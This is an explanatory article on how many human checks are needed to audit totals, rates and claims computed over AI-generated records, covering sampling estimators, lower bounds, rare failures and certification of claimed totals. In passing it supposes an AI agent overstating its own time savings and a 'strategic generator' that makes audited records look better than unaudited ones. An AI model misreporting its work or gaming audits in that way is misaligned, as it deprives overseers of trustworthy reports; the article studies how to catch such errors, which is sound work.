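# How many human checks does it take to audit a total computed over AI-generated records?

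## What it means to audit a total by sampling

An audit by sampling judges a figure computed over many records by checking only some of them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now publish many such figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gives an average time saving of about 80% over 100,000 conversations, based on estimates that the company's own model, Claude, made for each one. People cannot read every conversation behind these figures, so they need to know how many to check before they can trust the total.

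### One million tickets

Suppose a company's AI support agent closes 1,000,000 customer tickets in a month. For each ticket, the agent records how many staff minutes it saved and whether it broke company policy. The developer adds up the entries and publishes two totals, 4,000,000 minutes saved and 1,000 policy breaches. The example is invented, but the scale is realistic. Webex's *Momentum Meets Impact*, a marketing post, describes a Cisco support desk whose AI agent handles over 400,000 new cases a quarter and saves customers an average of four minutes per call.

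A *record* is one AI output, or one entry an AI wrote, that contributes a value to the total. For the total of minutes, each value is a number of minutes. For the number of breaches, each value is 1 if the agent broke policy and 0 if it did not, so that total is also a sum. The *claimed total* is the sum of the values as reported, and the *true total* is the sum they would have if people checked every record correctly. In a *human check*, a person establishes the true value of one record. The auditor tries to keep the number of checks low. At ten minutes a check, 1,000 checks would take one person about a month, and checking the full list would take more than eighty years of working time.

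The definition assumes that a human check gives the right answer, which isn't always true. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge model responses in mental health conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Minutes saved are even harder to check, because nobody observes how long the staff would have taken without the agent. Anthropic tested time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with tracked completion times. The developers' own estimates had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the tracked times, and those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw only each task's title and description, had 0.44. Even a high correlation would not show that the total is accurate, because if every entry were 20% too high, the entries would correlate perfectly with the true values and the sum would still be 20% too high. A checker who reads a ticket and guesses the minutes saved therefore doesn't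 fully meet the definition of a human check. A timed comparison with similar tickets that staff handled alone would come closer.

### Relative and additive error

An auditor has to decide in advance how wrong the answer may be. An *additive* error is a fixed amount, such as 200,000 minutes or 5 percentage points. A *relative* error is a fraction of the true total, and ε (epsilon) is the largest relative error the auditor accepts. If the true total is 4,000,000 minutes and ε = 5%, the auditor accepts any answer from 3,800,000 to 4,200,000 minutes.

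Because chance decides which records the auditor sees, an unlucky sample can mislead. The failure probability δ (delta) is the accepted chance that the answer is wrong by more than the audit promises. Bhattacharya, Mondal and Pradhan (2026), in *Almost Instance Optimal Sum and Moment Estimation Using Weighted Sampling*, put both quantities into one condition. If W is the true total and Ŵ the estimate, they require

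Pr( |Ŵ − W| > εW ) ≤ δ.

With ε and δ both at 5%, at most one audit in twenty may miss the true total by more than 5%.

The choice between relative and additive error matters a lot when events are rare. Suppose the agent broke policy 1,000 times, a rate of 0.1%. An answer within 5 percentage points could put the rate anywhere from zero to 5.1%, or from no breaches to 51,000, so an auditor could meet that standard by answering "zero" without opening a ticket. An answer within 5% relative error can be off by at most 50 breaches instead of 50,000, so it must lie between 950 and 1,050 breaches, or 0.095% to 0.105%.

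With a sample of 1,000 tickets, the audit's estimate falls within the stricter target's permitted range only about 37% of the time. Each sampled ticket represents 1,000 tickets on the list, so the estimate can only be 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on, and only 1,000 is within the range. To get that estimate, the sample must contain exactly one breach. That is the average number, but about 37% of samples contain none.

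A small additive error can be a large relative error. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives an example from document review, where a filter picks the documents that people will read. If 1% of all documents are relevant and an audit certifies that the relevant documents the filter missed make up at most 0.5% of the collection, the filter may still have missed half of the relevant documents.

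The rates that developers publish are often in this range or below it. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. In separate work on undesirable model behaviour, OpenAI researchers estimated rates as low as 0.001%, or one observed event in 100,000 samples. For a 95% chance of observing even one event in a sample of that size, the true rate has to be about 0.003%, and estimating the rate to within 5% takes far more than one event.

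### Drawing records and weighting them

Under *uniform sampling*, the auditor draws every record with the same probability. Under *value-proportional sampling*, a record's probability is proportional to its claimed value, so a ticket with 40 claimed minutes is ten times as likely to be drawn as a ticket with four.

*Better Sum Estimation via Weighted Sampling* (Beretta and Tětek, 2021) points out that uniform sampling can guarantee nothing useful about a total unless the sample grows in proportion to the list, because a smaller sample may miss one very large record. Suppose that in one ticket the agent found the cause of a recurring fault and really saved 400,000 staff minutes, a tenth of the month's total. A uniform sample of 1,000 tickets has about one chance in a thousand of including that ticket. Under value-proportional sampling, each draw has a 10% chance of picking it, and the probability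 that 50 draws include it at least once is above 99%.

A value-proportional sample contains too many large claims, so its plain average would be misleading. To correct for this, the auditor weights each sampled record by one over its chance of selection. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) proposed this method, now called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If record i has true value yᵢ and enters the sample with probability πᵢ, the estimate of the total is the sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled records. *Sampling from Finite Populations* (Montaquila and Kalton) explains why this works. A record with a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection counts 1,000 times when the auditor selects it and zero times otherwise, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the samples the auditor might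 have drawn equals the true total. Under uniform sampling, the formula reduces to the sample average multiplied by the number of records.

The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, from 1943, serves the same purpose when the auditor puts each record back before the next draw. The auditor divides each drawn value by the probability of drawing that record, then averages the results over all draws (Eden, Houen and colleagues, 2022, *Bias Reduction for Sum Estimation*). In an example with three tickets, the claimed total is 10 minutes and the true total is 8, because the agent overstated ticket C. Each of the last two columns of the table gives the estimate from a single draw, with the chance of that draw in brackets.

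| Ticket | Claimed minutes | True minutes | Uniform draw | Value-proportional draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 (33.3%) | 10 (10%) |
| B | 3 | 3 | 9 (33.3%) | 10 (30%) |
| C | 6 | 4 | 12 (33.3%) | 6.7 (60%) |
| Average estimate | | | 8 | 8 |

Estimates from both methods average out to the true total, although no single draw gives 8. The uniform estimates are more scattered, so the auditor needs more draws for the same precision.

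With value-proportional sampling, each draw gives an estimate of the true total, equal to the claimed total multiplied by the ratio of true to claimed minutes on that ticket. If every claim on the million-ticket list were correct, every ratio would be 1 and every draw would give 4,000,000 minutes. The advantage shrinks if the claims bear little relation to the truth. A ticket that claimed one minute but saved sixty would seldom be drawn, but when it was, the estimate from that draw would be 240,000,000 minutes.

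Unbiasedness also requires that every record whose true value is above zero have some chance of selection. Value-proportional sampling can violate this condition because it never selects a record with a claimed value of zero. Applied to the breach column, it would draw only from the 1,000 tickets that the agent marked as breaches, so people could find false alarms but never a breach that the agent failed to report. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari likewise prove that no amount of checking among the documents a filter selects can bound what the filter missed. An audit of the breach count therefore has to draw from the unmarked tickets too.

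The auditor must also know each record's chance of being selected. Eden and colleagues show that if the real probabilities differ from the assumed ones by up to some fraction, the standard estimate of a sum of non-negative values can be off by the same fraction on average. If a faulty export tool made breach tickets 10% less likely to be drawn than the auditor believed, the estimated number of breaches would be about 10% too low, however many tickets people checked. Eden and colleagues construct estimators that reduce this bias but require many more draws.

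In the ticket audit, the probability of drawing each record is easy to calculate because the developer has supplied a claimed value for every record. Much of the theoretical literature on value-proportional sampling addresses a harder case. Beretta and Tětek, as well as Bhattacharya and colleagues, study draws made in proportion to the true values when the total, and therefore each probability, is unknown. Their algorithms infer the total from how often the same record is drawn twice, which in the worst case takes on the order of √n/ε draws from a list of n records. For a million records and ε = 5%, that is 20,000 draws, up to a constant factor. An auditor who has the list of claims does not need these draws.

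### A fixed list and a random source

In the ticket example, the agent produces outputs at random, so the same customer message could have led to a different reply. The auditor also draws tickets at random. Only the randomness of the auditor's draw matters for an audit of last month's totals, because the 1,000,000 records are already fixed and each has a true value whether or not anyone checks it. Montaquila and Kalton describe survey sampling this way, with fixed values and a random selection.

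An auditor may instead want to know how often the agent tends to break policy, including on tickets it has yet to handle. For that purpose, last month's tickets are a random sample of what the model and the customers who write to it could produce. Checking all 1,000,000 tickets would give the exact count for last month but leave some doubt about the underlying rate. If the agent breaks policy on each ticket independently with a probability of 0.1%, the monthly count will usually fall between about 940 and 1,060, so one month of perfect checking estimates the underlying rate only to within about 6%.

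According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI simulates a model's responses to real past conversations before launch, counts the failures, and later compares the predicted frequency with production data. An audit of a finished month cannot replace this kind of forecast of how often a source will fail.

The abbreviation *i.i.d.*, for "independent and identically distributed", describes draws that are independent of each other and come from one fixed distribution. In the ticket audit it refers to the auditor's draws, and the auditor can make it true by using a random number generator and putting each record back. It carries no assumption about the tickets. One outage might produce 5,000 nearly identical tickets with the same breach in each, and the weighted estimate would remain unbiased. (Draws without replacement are not strictly independent.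 They are slightly more precise, and for 1,000 draws from a million records the difference is negligible.)

When the question concerns the source, i.i.d. becomes an assumption about the outputs themselves, which is much easier to violate. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) assumes that an auditor can collect fresh, independent data points from the world, but acknowledges that such samples are very hard to guarantee in real conditions.

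Suppose that people check 1,000 of a million tickets and find no breach. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what such checks establish by themselves from what the sampling design adds. By themselves, the checks are compatible with any number of breaches from zero to 999,000 among the remaining tickets. Large numbers are improbable only because the auditor selected the tickets at random. Even a random sample can miss a low error rate. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a spot check of 100 randomly sampled messages from one user found no obvious misclassifications. If 3% of the messages had been misclassified, a sample of 100 would still have contained none of them about one time in twenty.

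### Two tasks and four views

An auditor of the 4,000,000 minutes can attempt either estimation or certification. *Estimation* means finding the true total, perhaps 3,100,000, to within ε, whatever the developer claimed. *Certification* means either accepting the claimed total as close to the truth or finding an invalid record, such as a ticket with 30 claimed minutes where the checker found five. *Certified Computation from Unreliable Datasets* (Gouleakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) defines certification so that it fails only if the claimed total is far from the sum of the valid records and the checks have found no invalid one. A single bad ticket proves that the list contains an error, but it does not reveal the true total, and the claimed total may still be nearly right.

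There are four main views on how many human checks an audit takes. The most pessimistic about the number of checks is that it grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the error ε quadruples it. Others hold that checking a claimed total takes fewer checks than estimating it, so an auditor who only needs to certify the total can avoid this growth. A third view is that people need to do little of the work, because developers can evaluate records in bulk while auditors spot-check them. AI graders, which are models that score records cheaply but with unknown errors, can then take over most of the remaining checks. The last view is that sample size doesn't matter if a strategic generator, meaning a model or developer that adapts its outputs to the audit, can make the checked records look better than the rest.

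## The view that halving the error quadruples the human checks

An auditor who can estimate a breach rate to within 5% after 1,500 checks will need about 6,000 to get within 2.5% and about 24,000 to get within 1.25%. On the most pessimistic view of auditing, this growth is a mathematical limit that auditors cannot avoid by choosing records more cleverly. The argument combines an upper bound and a lower bound. The upper bound shows that a number of checks proportional to 1/ε² is enough to get within an error of ε, and the lower bound shows that every method needs roughly that many.

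### Why that many checks are enough

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that half of all tickets contain a breach. The auditor draws n tickets uniformly, putting each one back, and people mark a breach as 1 and a clean ticket as 0. If the true rate is p, a single draw has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n draws has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves

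Var(average) = p(1 − p)/n.

The typical distance between the average and the true rate is the square root of this variance. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many checks.

Chebyshev's inequality says that the chance of the average missing the true rate by more than some amount a is at most the variance divided by a². At a rate of 50%, a relative error of 5% is 2.5 percentage points, and the inequality guarantees that precision after 8,000 checks, with a failure probability δ of 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the fact that every value lies between 0 and 1, requires ln(2/δ)/(2a²) checks, or about 2,950 here. The normal approximation, which survey statisticians commonly use, gives 1,537 but no strict guarantee. The three methods differ by a constant factor, and each has the square of the error in the denominator.

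### Two coins

The lower bound has to hold for every method an auditor could use, including ones not yet invented. The usual proof replaces the estimation problem with an easier one and shows that even that problem takes many checks.

Suppose a coin toss decided whether each ticket contains a breach. Coin A produces a breach with probability 50%, and coin B with probability 50% + ε, which is 55% when ε = 5%. An auditor who could reliably estimate the rate to within slightly less than 2.5 percentage points could tell which coin had produced the list. Estimating the rate that accurately therefore takes at least as many checks as telling the coins apart.

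One checked ticket carries very little information about the coin. A breach is 1.1 times as likely under coin B as under coin A (0.55/0.50), and a clean ticket is 0.9 times as likely (0.45/0.50). Statisticians measure evidence by the logarithm of such a ratio, because the logarithms for independent observations add up. A breach therefore counts 0.095 towards B, and a clean ticket counts 0.105 towards A. If the list came from coin A, breaches and clean tickets are equally common, so the two amounts nearly cancel and leave an average of 0.005 per ticket in favour of A. In general the average is

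−½ ln(1 − 4ε²) ≈ 2ε².

This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two coins for a single toss. Each ticket shifts the evidence by about 2ε in one direction or the other, but these shifts mostly cancel, leaving an average of about 2ε² per ticket. This cancellation produces the square in the audit bound. Moving coin B from 55% to 52.5% halves ε, which cuts the average evidence per ticket to a quarter.

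After n tickets, the average evidence is about 2nε². The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality converts this into a limit on how well anyone can guess. Whatever rule the auditor follows, the chance of wrongly naming B when the coin is A, plus the chance of wrongly naming A when the coin is B, is at least ½e^(−2nε²). If neither chance may exceed δ, then 2δ must be at least that large, and rearranging gives

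n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / (2ε²).

With ε and δ both at 5%, the auditor needs at least about 320 checks. Halving ε raises the minimum to about 1,290. With ε still at 5%, reducing δ from 5% to 1% only doubles the minimum, to about 640, so greater confidence requires far fewer extra checks than greater precision. The true requirement when both are 5% lies between 320 and the figures from the upper bound, so the proof establishes how the number of checks grows but does not determine the constant precisely.

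Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, proved a bound of this kind for fixed lists. They compared lists in which exactly 50% + a of the entries are ones with lists in which exactly 50% − a are, with the entries in random order. Because the order is random, it makes no difference where an algorithm looks, and only the number of ones it finds can help. The proof covers adaptive methods, which choose the next record in light of what the earlier ones contained. Any method with additive error a needs at least

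(1/(4a²)) · ln(1/(8e√π · δ))

checks, which matches Hoeffding's upper bound up to a constant factor.

The explicit formula is weaker than the growth rate suggests. It is positive only if δ is below about 2.6%, so it gives no useful lower bound at the customary 5%. The proof also assumes that the sample is no larger than a quarter of the square root of the list's length, which is 250 tickets for a list of a million. Even when these conditions fail, the limit still holds for an auditor who draws uniformly and puts each ticket back, because the coin argument applies directly.

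A more important assumption is that all unopened tickets look alike to the auditor. But a developer's claimed values or an AI grader's scores may distinguish some tickets from others before anyone opens them.

### Rare failures

The coin example used a rate of 50%, where failures are plentiful. Huber (2022), in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, gives the version for any rate p. Setting the standard deviation of the average equal to εp, the error the auditor will accept, gives n = (1 − p)/(pε²). For a chosen level of confidence, the normal approximation multiplies this by z², where z is 1.96 at 95%:

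n ≈ z²(1 − p)/(pε²).

The table gives the number of checks at 95% confidence. The last column adjusts for the fact that the ticket list has an end.

| Failure rate p | ε = 10% | ε = 5% | ε = 2.5% | ε = 5%, list of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 384 | 1,537 | 6,146 | 1,534 |
| 10% | 3,460 | 13,800 | 55,300 | 13,600 |
| 1% | 38,000 | 152,000 | 608,000 | 132,000 |
| 0.1% | 384,000 | 1,535,000 | 6,140,000 | 606,000 |

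The numbers rise so steeply because precision depends on how many failures people find, and clean tickets add almost nothing to it. For rare failures and ε = 5%, the auditor has to find about 1,537 failures. If 0.1% of tickets fail, that takes about 1.5 million checks.

The support agent's list has only 1,000,000 tickets and 1,000 breaches, so the formula requires more tickets than exist. An auditor who never draws the same ticket twice can apply the *finite-population correction*, which replaces n with n/(1 + n/N) for a list of N records. Each check establishes a ticket's exact value, so uncertainty remains only about the unchecked tickets, which become fewer as the sample grows. The correction lowers the requirement to about 606,000 tickets, which would still take one person about fifty years at ten minutes a check. The rule of four also no longer holds, because halving the error from 5%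 to 2.5% raises the requirement from 606,000 tickets to about 860,000.

Huber points out that to choose n with this formula, the auditor must already know p, the quantity the audit is meant to find. Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross solved this problem in 2000 by fixing the number of failures instead of the number of checks. People check randomly drawn records until they have found k failures. If that takes T checks, the estimate of p is about k/T. The necessary k depends only on ε and δ, so the auditor can set it without knowing p.

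Huber's earlier refinement of the method adds artificial randomness to the waiting times so that the relative error has exactly the same distribution whatever the rate is. For ε = 10% and δ = 1%, it requires 661 failures, almost the same number as the normal approximation gives. At a rate of 0.1%, finding them would take 661,000 checks on average. Huber's 2022 paper adds a two-stage method that reduces the work by about a quarter when the rate is 90%. The gain disappears at a rate of 10%, so the method doesn't help an auditor looking for rare breaches.

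Confirming OpenAI's 0.07% rate of possible psychosis or mania to within 5% would take about 2.2 million human checks. Doing the same for the 0.001% rates its researchers have estimated for undesirable behaviour would take about 154 million. OpenAI's clinicians also disagreed with each other too often for the labels behind the mental health estimate to support that precision.

### Uneven values

Minutes saved vary from ticket to ticket, and the cost of estimating their total depends on how much. The relevant measure is the *coefficient of variation* (CV), the standard deviation of the values divided by their mean. Under uniform sampling, the auditor needs

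n ≈ z²(CV)²/ε²

checks. The formula for rare failures is a special case, because a column of ones and zeros has a squared CV of (1 − p)/p. If the minutes have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the CV is 1 and the auditor needs 1,537 checks for ε = 5%. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, the number is about 13,800.

A single huge record can make uniform sampling useless. In the earlier example, one ticket accounts for 400,000 of the month's 4,000,000 minutes. That ticket alone raises the CV to about 100, and the formula with the finite-population correction gives 939,000 checks. A sample that misses the ticket will usually put the total near 3,600,000 minutes, which is 10% too low. To have a 95% chance of including it, the auditor must check 950,000 of the million tickets, which is close to the formula's result.

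The auditor is also unlikely to notice the problem. A uniform sample of 1,000 tickets will almost certainly miss the huge one, and the tickets it contains may vary little. The sample's standard deviation would then be small, so the auditor would report a narrow margin of error around the wrong total.

For this reason, strict guarantees for uneven values require outside knowledge. *An optimal (ε, δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables* (Huber, 2017) assumes that the user knows an upper bound c on the CV. As ε and δ become small, about 2c² ln(1/δ)/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient. With c = 1 and both ε and δ at 5%, this comes to about 2,400. An auditor who sets c = 1 for the list with the huge ticket has no guarantee, because that list's CV is greater than 1.

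Claimed values can supply some of this knowledge. Eden and colleagues give the variance of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which for m draws is

(1/m) · Σ qᵢ(xᵢ/qᵢ − S)²,

where xᵢ is the true value of record i, qᵢ the probability of drawing it and S the true total. Under value-proportional sampling, the size of the ticket drops out of xᵢ/qᵢ, and only the variation in the ratios of true to claimed minutes remains. If the agent had correctly claimed the 400,000 minutes, the huge ticket would do no harm.

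Suppose that the ratios average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their CV is 0.25, so about 96 checks are enough for ε = 5%, compared with 1,537 for uniform sampling with a CV of 1. Good claims reduce the number of checks by a factor of sixteen in this example, but halving ε still quadruples it, from 96 to 384.

Very good claims can change the growth itself. Jones (2017), in *A New Approximation Scheme for Monte Carlo Applications*, restates the general theorem of Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross for values between 0 and 1 with mean μ and variance σ². Any method with relative error ε and failure probability δ needs, on average and up to a constant factor, at least

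ln(2/δ) · max(σ², εμ)/(εμ)²

samples. When the variance is the larger of the two terms, this is the familiar growth with 1/ε². When εμ is larger, one factor of εμ cancels and the cost grows only with 1/ε.

Such a case arises if the agent's claims were exactly right except on tickets that saved nothing but carry 1% of the claimed minutes. Each value-proportional draw then gives a ratio of 1 with probability 99% and 0 otherwise, so σ² is 0.0099. For ε = 5%, εμ is 0.0495, five times σ². Halving ε then only doubles the number of draws given by the matching upper bound, from about 214 to about 428. The number of draws grows with 1/ε² again once ε falls below 1%.

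An auditor does not know in advance that the claims are this good, so the algorithm of Dagum and colleagues first makes a rough estimate of the mean, then estimates the variance, and only then sets the size of the main sample. Halving the error therefore does quadruple the checks for rates and for values that vary substantially, but the theorem that supports this view has an exception for values that hardly vary.

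### Sampling without a list of claims

Weighted sampling can also help when nobody has supplied a list of claims. Suppose a staffing system can pick a random minute of saved time and return the ticket it belongs to and that ticket's value. The chance of drawing a ticket is then proportional to the minutes it actually saved, but the auditor doesn't know the total or the number of tickets.

This is the setting of Beretta and Tětek's worst-case figure of √n/ε draws. Growth with 1/ε looks like an exception to the rule of four, and it arises because their method counts repeats. Among m draws there are about m²/2 pairs, so doubling the number of draws quadruples the number of repeats. The auditor still needs about 1/ε² repeats, so halving the error takes four times as many repeats but only twice as many draws. The drawback is the factor √n, which is 1,000 for the ticket list.

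Lists with equal values need the most draws, because repeats are rarest in them. In October 2026, Bhattacharya and colleagues showed how the number of draws falls when a few records dominate. Their measure of concentration, written here as s, is the square root of the sum of the squared selection probabilities. It is 0.001 for a million equal records and about 0.1 if one record makes up a tenth of the total. Their algorithm needs a number of draws proportional to 1/(ε²s), plus a term that does not depend on ε.

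The algorithm first draws records until one repeats, and uses the number of draws to estimate s. It then collects a small set of records with known values, or a single record if one is large enough. Finally, it makes fresh draws and counts how often they fall in that set. If the set adds up to 400,000 minutes and 10% of the fresh draws fall in it, the total must be about 4,000,000 minutes. Estimating that 10% is the coin problem again, which is why the formula includes 1/ε² again.

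Their lower bound is 1/(εs), up to a constant. It holds for lists with a fixed number of blocks, each containing at least 1/ε² records of equal value. They also construct lists with constant s that require 1/ε² draws. The title calls the result "almost" instance optimal, meaning close to the best possible for each particular list, because the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of 1/ε. Ignoring constants, the range at ε = 5% is 200 to 4,000 draws for the list with one dominant record. For a million equal records, it is 20,000 to 400,000, and the older method already achieves the lower figure.

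As written, the new algorithm is unusable on the ticket list because the constants in one of its steps imply a sample of at least 80 trillion draws. Those constants are there to make the proof work. The paper's contribution is its description of how the number of human checks depends on the list.

### Are better models harder to audit?

The formula for relative error requires more checks when failures are rarer. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, turns this into a general warning that "better models are harder to audit". The paper's main theorem, however, concerns *calibration*, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, rather than the totals and rates discussed so far. A calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence. The *calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

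Let p be the model's error rate, m the number of answers that people have labelled as right or wrong, and L a limit on how quickly the gap can change as the stated confidence changes. Wang proves that, in the worst case, no method can estimate the calibration error more accurately than about

(Lp/m)^(1/3),

apart from a logarithmic factor in the lower bound, and that a standard method achieves this. Reaching an additive error d therefore takes about Lp/d³ labels, so halving the error multiplies the number of labels by eight.

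The cube arises because the auditor has to sort answers into bins by confidence to measure the gap at each level. With few bins, gaps of opposite sign inside a bin can cancel and go unnoticed, but with many, each bin contains so few answers that the measured gaps are mostly noise. Even with the best number of bins, the error shrinks only with the cube root of m. Estimating a breach rate or a total of minutes requires no bins, so the cube does not apply to them.

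Wang estimates that for a model with a 16% error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions, the smallest difference an evaluator can detect is about 0.006 for accuracy and 0.028 for calibration. (With the stated L of 1.4, the formula gives 0.025 for calibration.) If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test, the calibration error shrinks with √(p/m) instead, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

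Whether the slogan holds also depends on how precise the answer has to be. At a fixed additive error d, the requirement of Lp/d³ labels falls as the model improves. It rises only if the auditor requires an error proportional to p, in which case it grows with 1/p². For an ordinary failure rate at a fixed relative error, the number of labels grows with 1/p, as in the table above. Wang's warning therefore holds for breach rates, but the reason is the long-known difficulty of measuring rare events, and the growth is slower than for calibration.

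For settings meant to illustrate high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act, Wang calculates that an auditor would need 1,250,000 labels, more than the roughly 707,000 in three large public collections of chest X-rays. The calculation assumes ten demographic groups, the smallest of them 5% of the population, an error rate of 5%, L = 1 and a calibration error measured to within 0.02 for every group. A similar calculation for medical software under the US Food and Drug Administration, with eight groups, an error rate of 2% and a precision of 0.01, gives 3,200,000 labels.

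These totals are too high even on Wang's assumptions. Each group in the European example needs 6,250 labels, so the auditor has to draw 125,000 people at random to get enough from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Wang then multiplies by ten, as if every group needed its own random sample, but the same 125,000 people already include at least about 6,250 from each of the other groups. Without the multiplication, the requirements are 125,000 and 400,000 labels, both smaller than the collections Wang calls insufficient. For a plain failure rate of 5%, measured to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, about 456 labels per group would be enough.

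### A ceiling instead of an estimate

For many safety questions, the auditor only needs to know that the breach rate is below some limit, not whether it is 0.04% or 0.05%. This is the simplest reply to the pessimistic view, because showing that the rate is below a limit takes far fewer human checks than estimating it.

If the true rate is 0.1% or more, the chance that n random tickets are all clean is at most 0.999ⁿ. That falls below 5% at n = 2,995. An auditor who checks 2,995 tickets and finds no breach can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The general formula is approximately

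n ≈ ln(1/δ)/p,

where p is the ceiling. It contains no ε, and for the ticket list it gives about one two-hundredth of the 606,000 checks that an estimate to within 5% would take.

The small number of checks is enough only if the sample contains no breaches, and a list can meet the limit and still fail this test. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 2,995 tickets has only about a 22% chance of containing no breaches. For that chance to reach 95%, the month's million tickets could include no more than about 17 breaches. The auditor can allow a few breaches in the sample by checking more tickets, for example about 7,750 to allow up to three.

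For the support agent, with its 1,000 breaches, a sample of 2,995 tickets would contain three breaches on average. Finding three would let the auditor say only that the rate is below about 0.26%, or 2,600 breaches a month. That may be enough to decide whether the agent can stay in service. It would not be enough to show that breaches had fallen by a tenth since the previous month, because the difference between two upper limits does not measure the change in breaches. Showing that takes two estimates, each with an error well below a tenth, and therefore the large numbers of checks in the table.

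Ceilings also take more checks to establish when outputs get longer but the number of failures in them stays the same. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) studied this in *More Claims, Less Evidence* for AI-generated summaries and reports, treating each factual statement as a separate record. A reviewer checks a fixed number of statements and passes the document if all of them are correct. They examined how likely a document that passed is to contain no false statements, given even odds before the review.

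With five checks and two false statements in every bad document, a bad document passes 22% of the time if it has 10 statements and 88% of the time if it has 80. The probability that a document that passed is free of errors therefore falls from 82% to 53%, only slightly above the 50% before checking. To keep that probability at 80% or more, the reviewer has to check 5 statements out of 10 but 40 out of 80. Bańka and Chudziak built their documents from benchmark statements with known labels and assumed perfect checking, so their experiment confirms the probability calculation but does not test real AI-written reports.

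The decline is much smaller if the number of errors grows with the length of the text. When a fifth of the statements in every bad document were false, the probability fell only from 82% to 76%. For the ticket list, too, it matters whether the error rate or the number of errors is held fixed. If the agent handles ten million tickets and the auditor still wants a ceiling of 0.1%, 2,995 clean checks are still enough. If the limit is 1,000 breaches in total, the permitted rate drops to 0.01% and the auditor needs about 30,000 clean checks.

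Putting an upper limit on the number of failures takes a very large number of checks when even a handful would matter. To show with 95% confidence that a million tickets contain at most ten breaches, people would have to check about 238,000 of them and find no breaches. To show with the same confidence that there are none, they would have to check 950,000.

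## The view that checking a claimed total is cheaper than estimating it

When a developer publishes a total, such as 4,000,000 saved minutes, the auditor can test that figure and may only want to know whether it is too high. Gouleakis and colleagues prove that a number of checks proportional to 1/ε is enough for this test, where ε is the allowed error, so halving the error doubles the checks instead of quadrupling them. Financial auditors and election officials save work in much the same way. With AI records, how much work this saves depends on how accurate the records already are.

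### Fifty-nine checks

Gouleakis and colleagues model every record as either valid or invalid, and the true total is the sum of the valid records. A ticket that claimed 30 minutes but saved five is invalid, so the true total excludes all 30 minutes. Values cannot be negative, so invalid records can only make the claimed total too high.

The auditor draws tickets in proportion to their claimed minutes. If invalid tickets hold more than a fraction ε of the claimed total, each draw has a chance above ε of picking one of them, and a chance below 1 − ε of missing them all. Because the draws are independent, the chance that k draws all miss is at most

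(1 − ε)ᵏ.

To keep this chance at or below δ, the auditor needs about ln(1/δ)/ε draws, as with a ceiling on the breach rate. With δ = 5%, that is 59 checks for ε = 5% and 299 for ε = 1%. If people check 59 tickets and find them all valid, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that at least 3,800,000 of the 4,000,000 minutes are genuine. The number of checks does not depend on the length of the list, so 59 would also be enough for a billion tickets.

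No method can work with fewer checks on a long list of equal claims. If the invalid 5% are scattered at random, an auditor who checks 58 tickets has a 5.1% chance of missing every invalid one, whichever tickets the auditor picks.

The square disappears because the evidence does not cancel as it did in the two-coin proof. The auditor compares a list with no invalid tickets to one with 5% of its value invalid. Every valid ticket is slight evidence for the clean list, and one invalid ticket rules it out.

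The guarantee also covers tickets that are only partly wrong, because a ticket cannot overstate its minutes by more than the amount it claims. If the correct values add up to less than 95% of the claimed total, the overstated tickets must account for more than 5% of the claimed minutes, and 59 draws will probably include at least one of them.

But a checker who treats every discrepancy as an error will reject almost any list of minutes, since even an agent's rounding of 3.8 minutes up to 4 makes an entry invalid. The auditor can allow some tolerance, but the checks then support a weaker conclusion. If a ticket passes when the actual minutes saved are at least 90% of the minutes claimed, 59 passes show only that the true total is at least 85.5% of the claimed total, or 3,420,000 minutes.

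Some tickets may also have added to staff time instead of saving it. Gouleakis and colleagues extend their method to any result that changes by at most a known weight when a record is removed. For a net total, the weight is the size of the entry, ignoring its sign. Suppose the 4,000,000 minutes consist of 5,000,000 saved and 1,000,000 lost. The sizes of the entries add up to 6,000,000, and 5% of the net figure is 3.3% of that, so the auditor needs 89 checks instead of 59. A net saving of 400,000 minutes from entries whose sizes add up to 4,000,000 would take 598 checks.

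### After the first invalid record

Certification stops at the first invalid ticket, and the auditor still has no reliable total. Gouleakis and colleagues describe two ways to continue and count the checks differently for each.

In *weak correction*, the auditor removes the invalid record and starts a new round of checks. If one round takes v checks and people find j invalid records, the audit may take up to (j + 1)v checks. Each restart also gives a bad list another chance to pass. The simple remedy is to make each round large enough that a bad list is unlikely to pass even with a million restarts. For the ticket list and ε = 5%, this raises the size of a round from 59 checks to 328.

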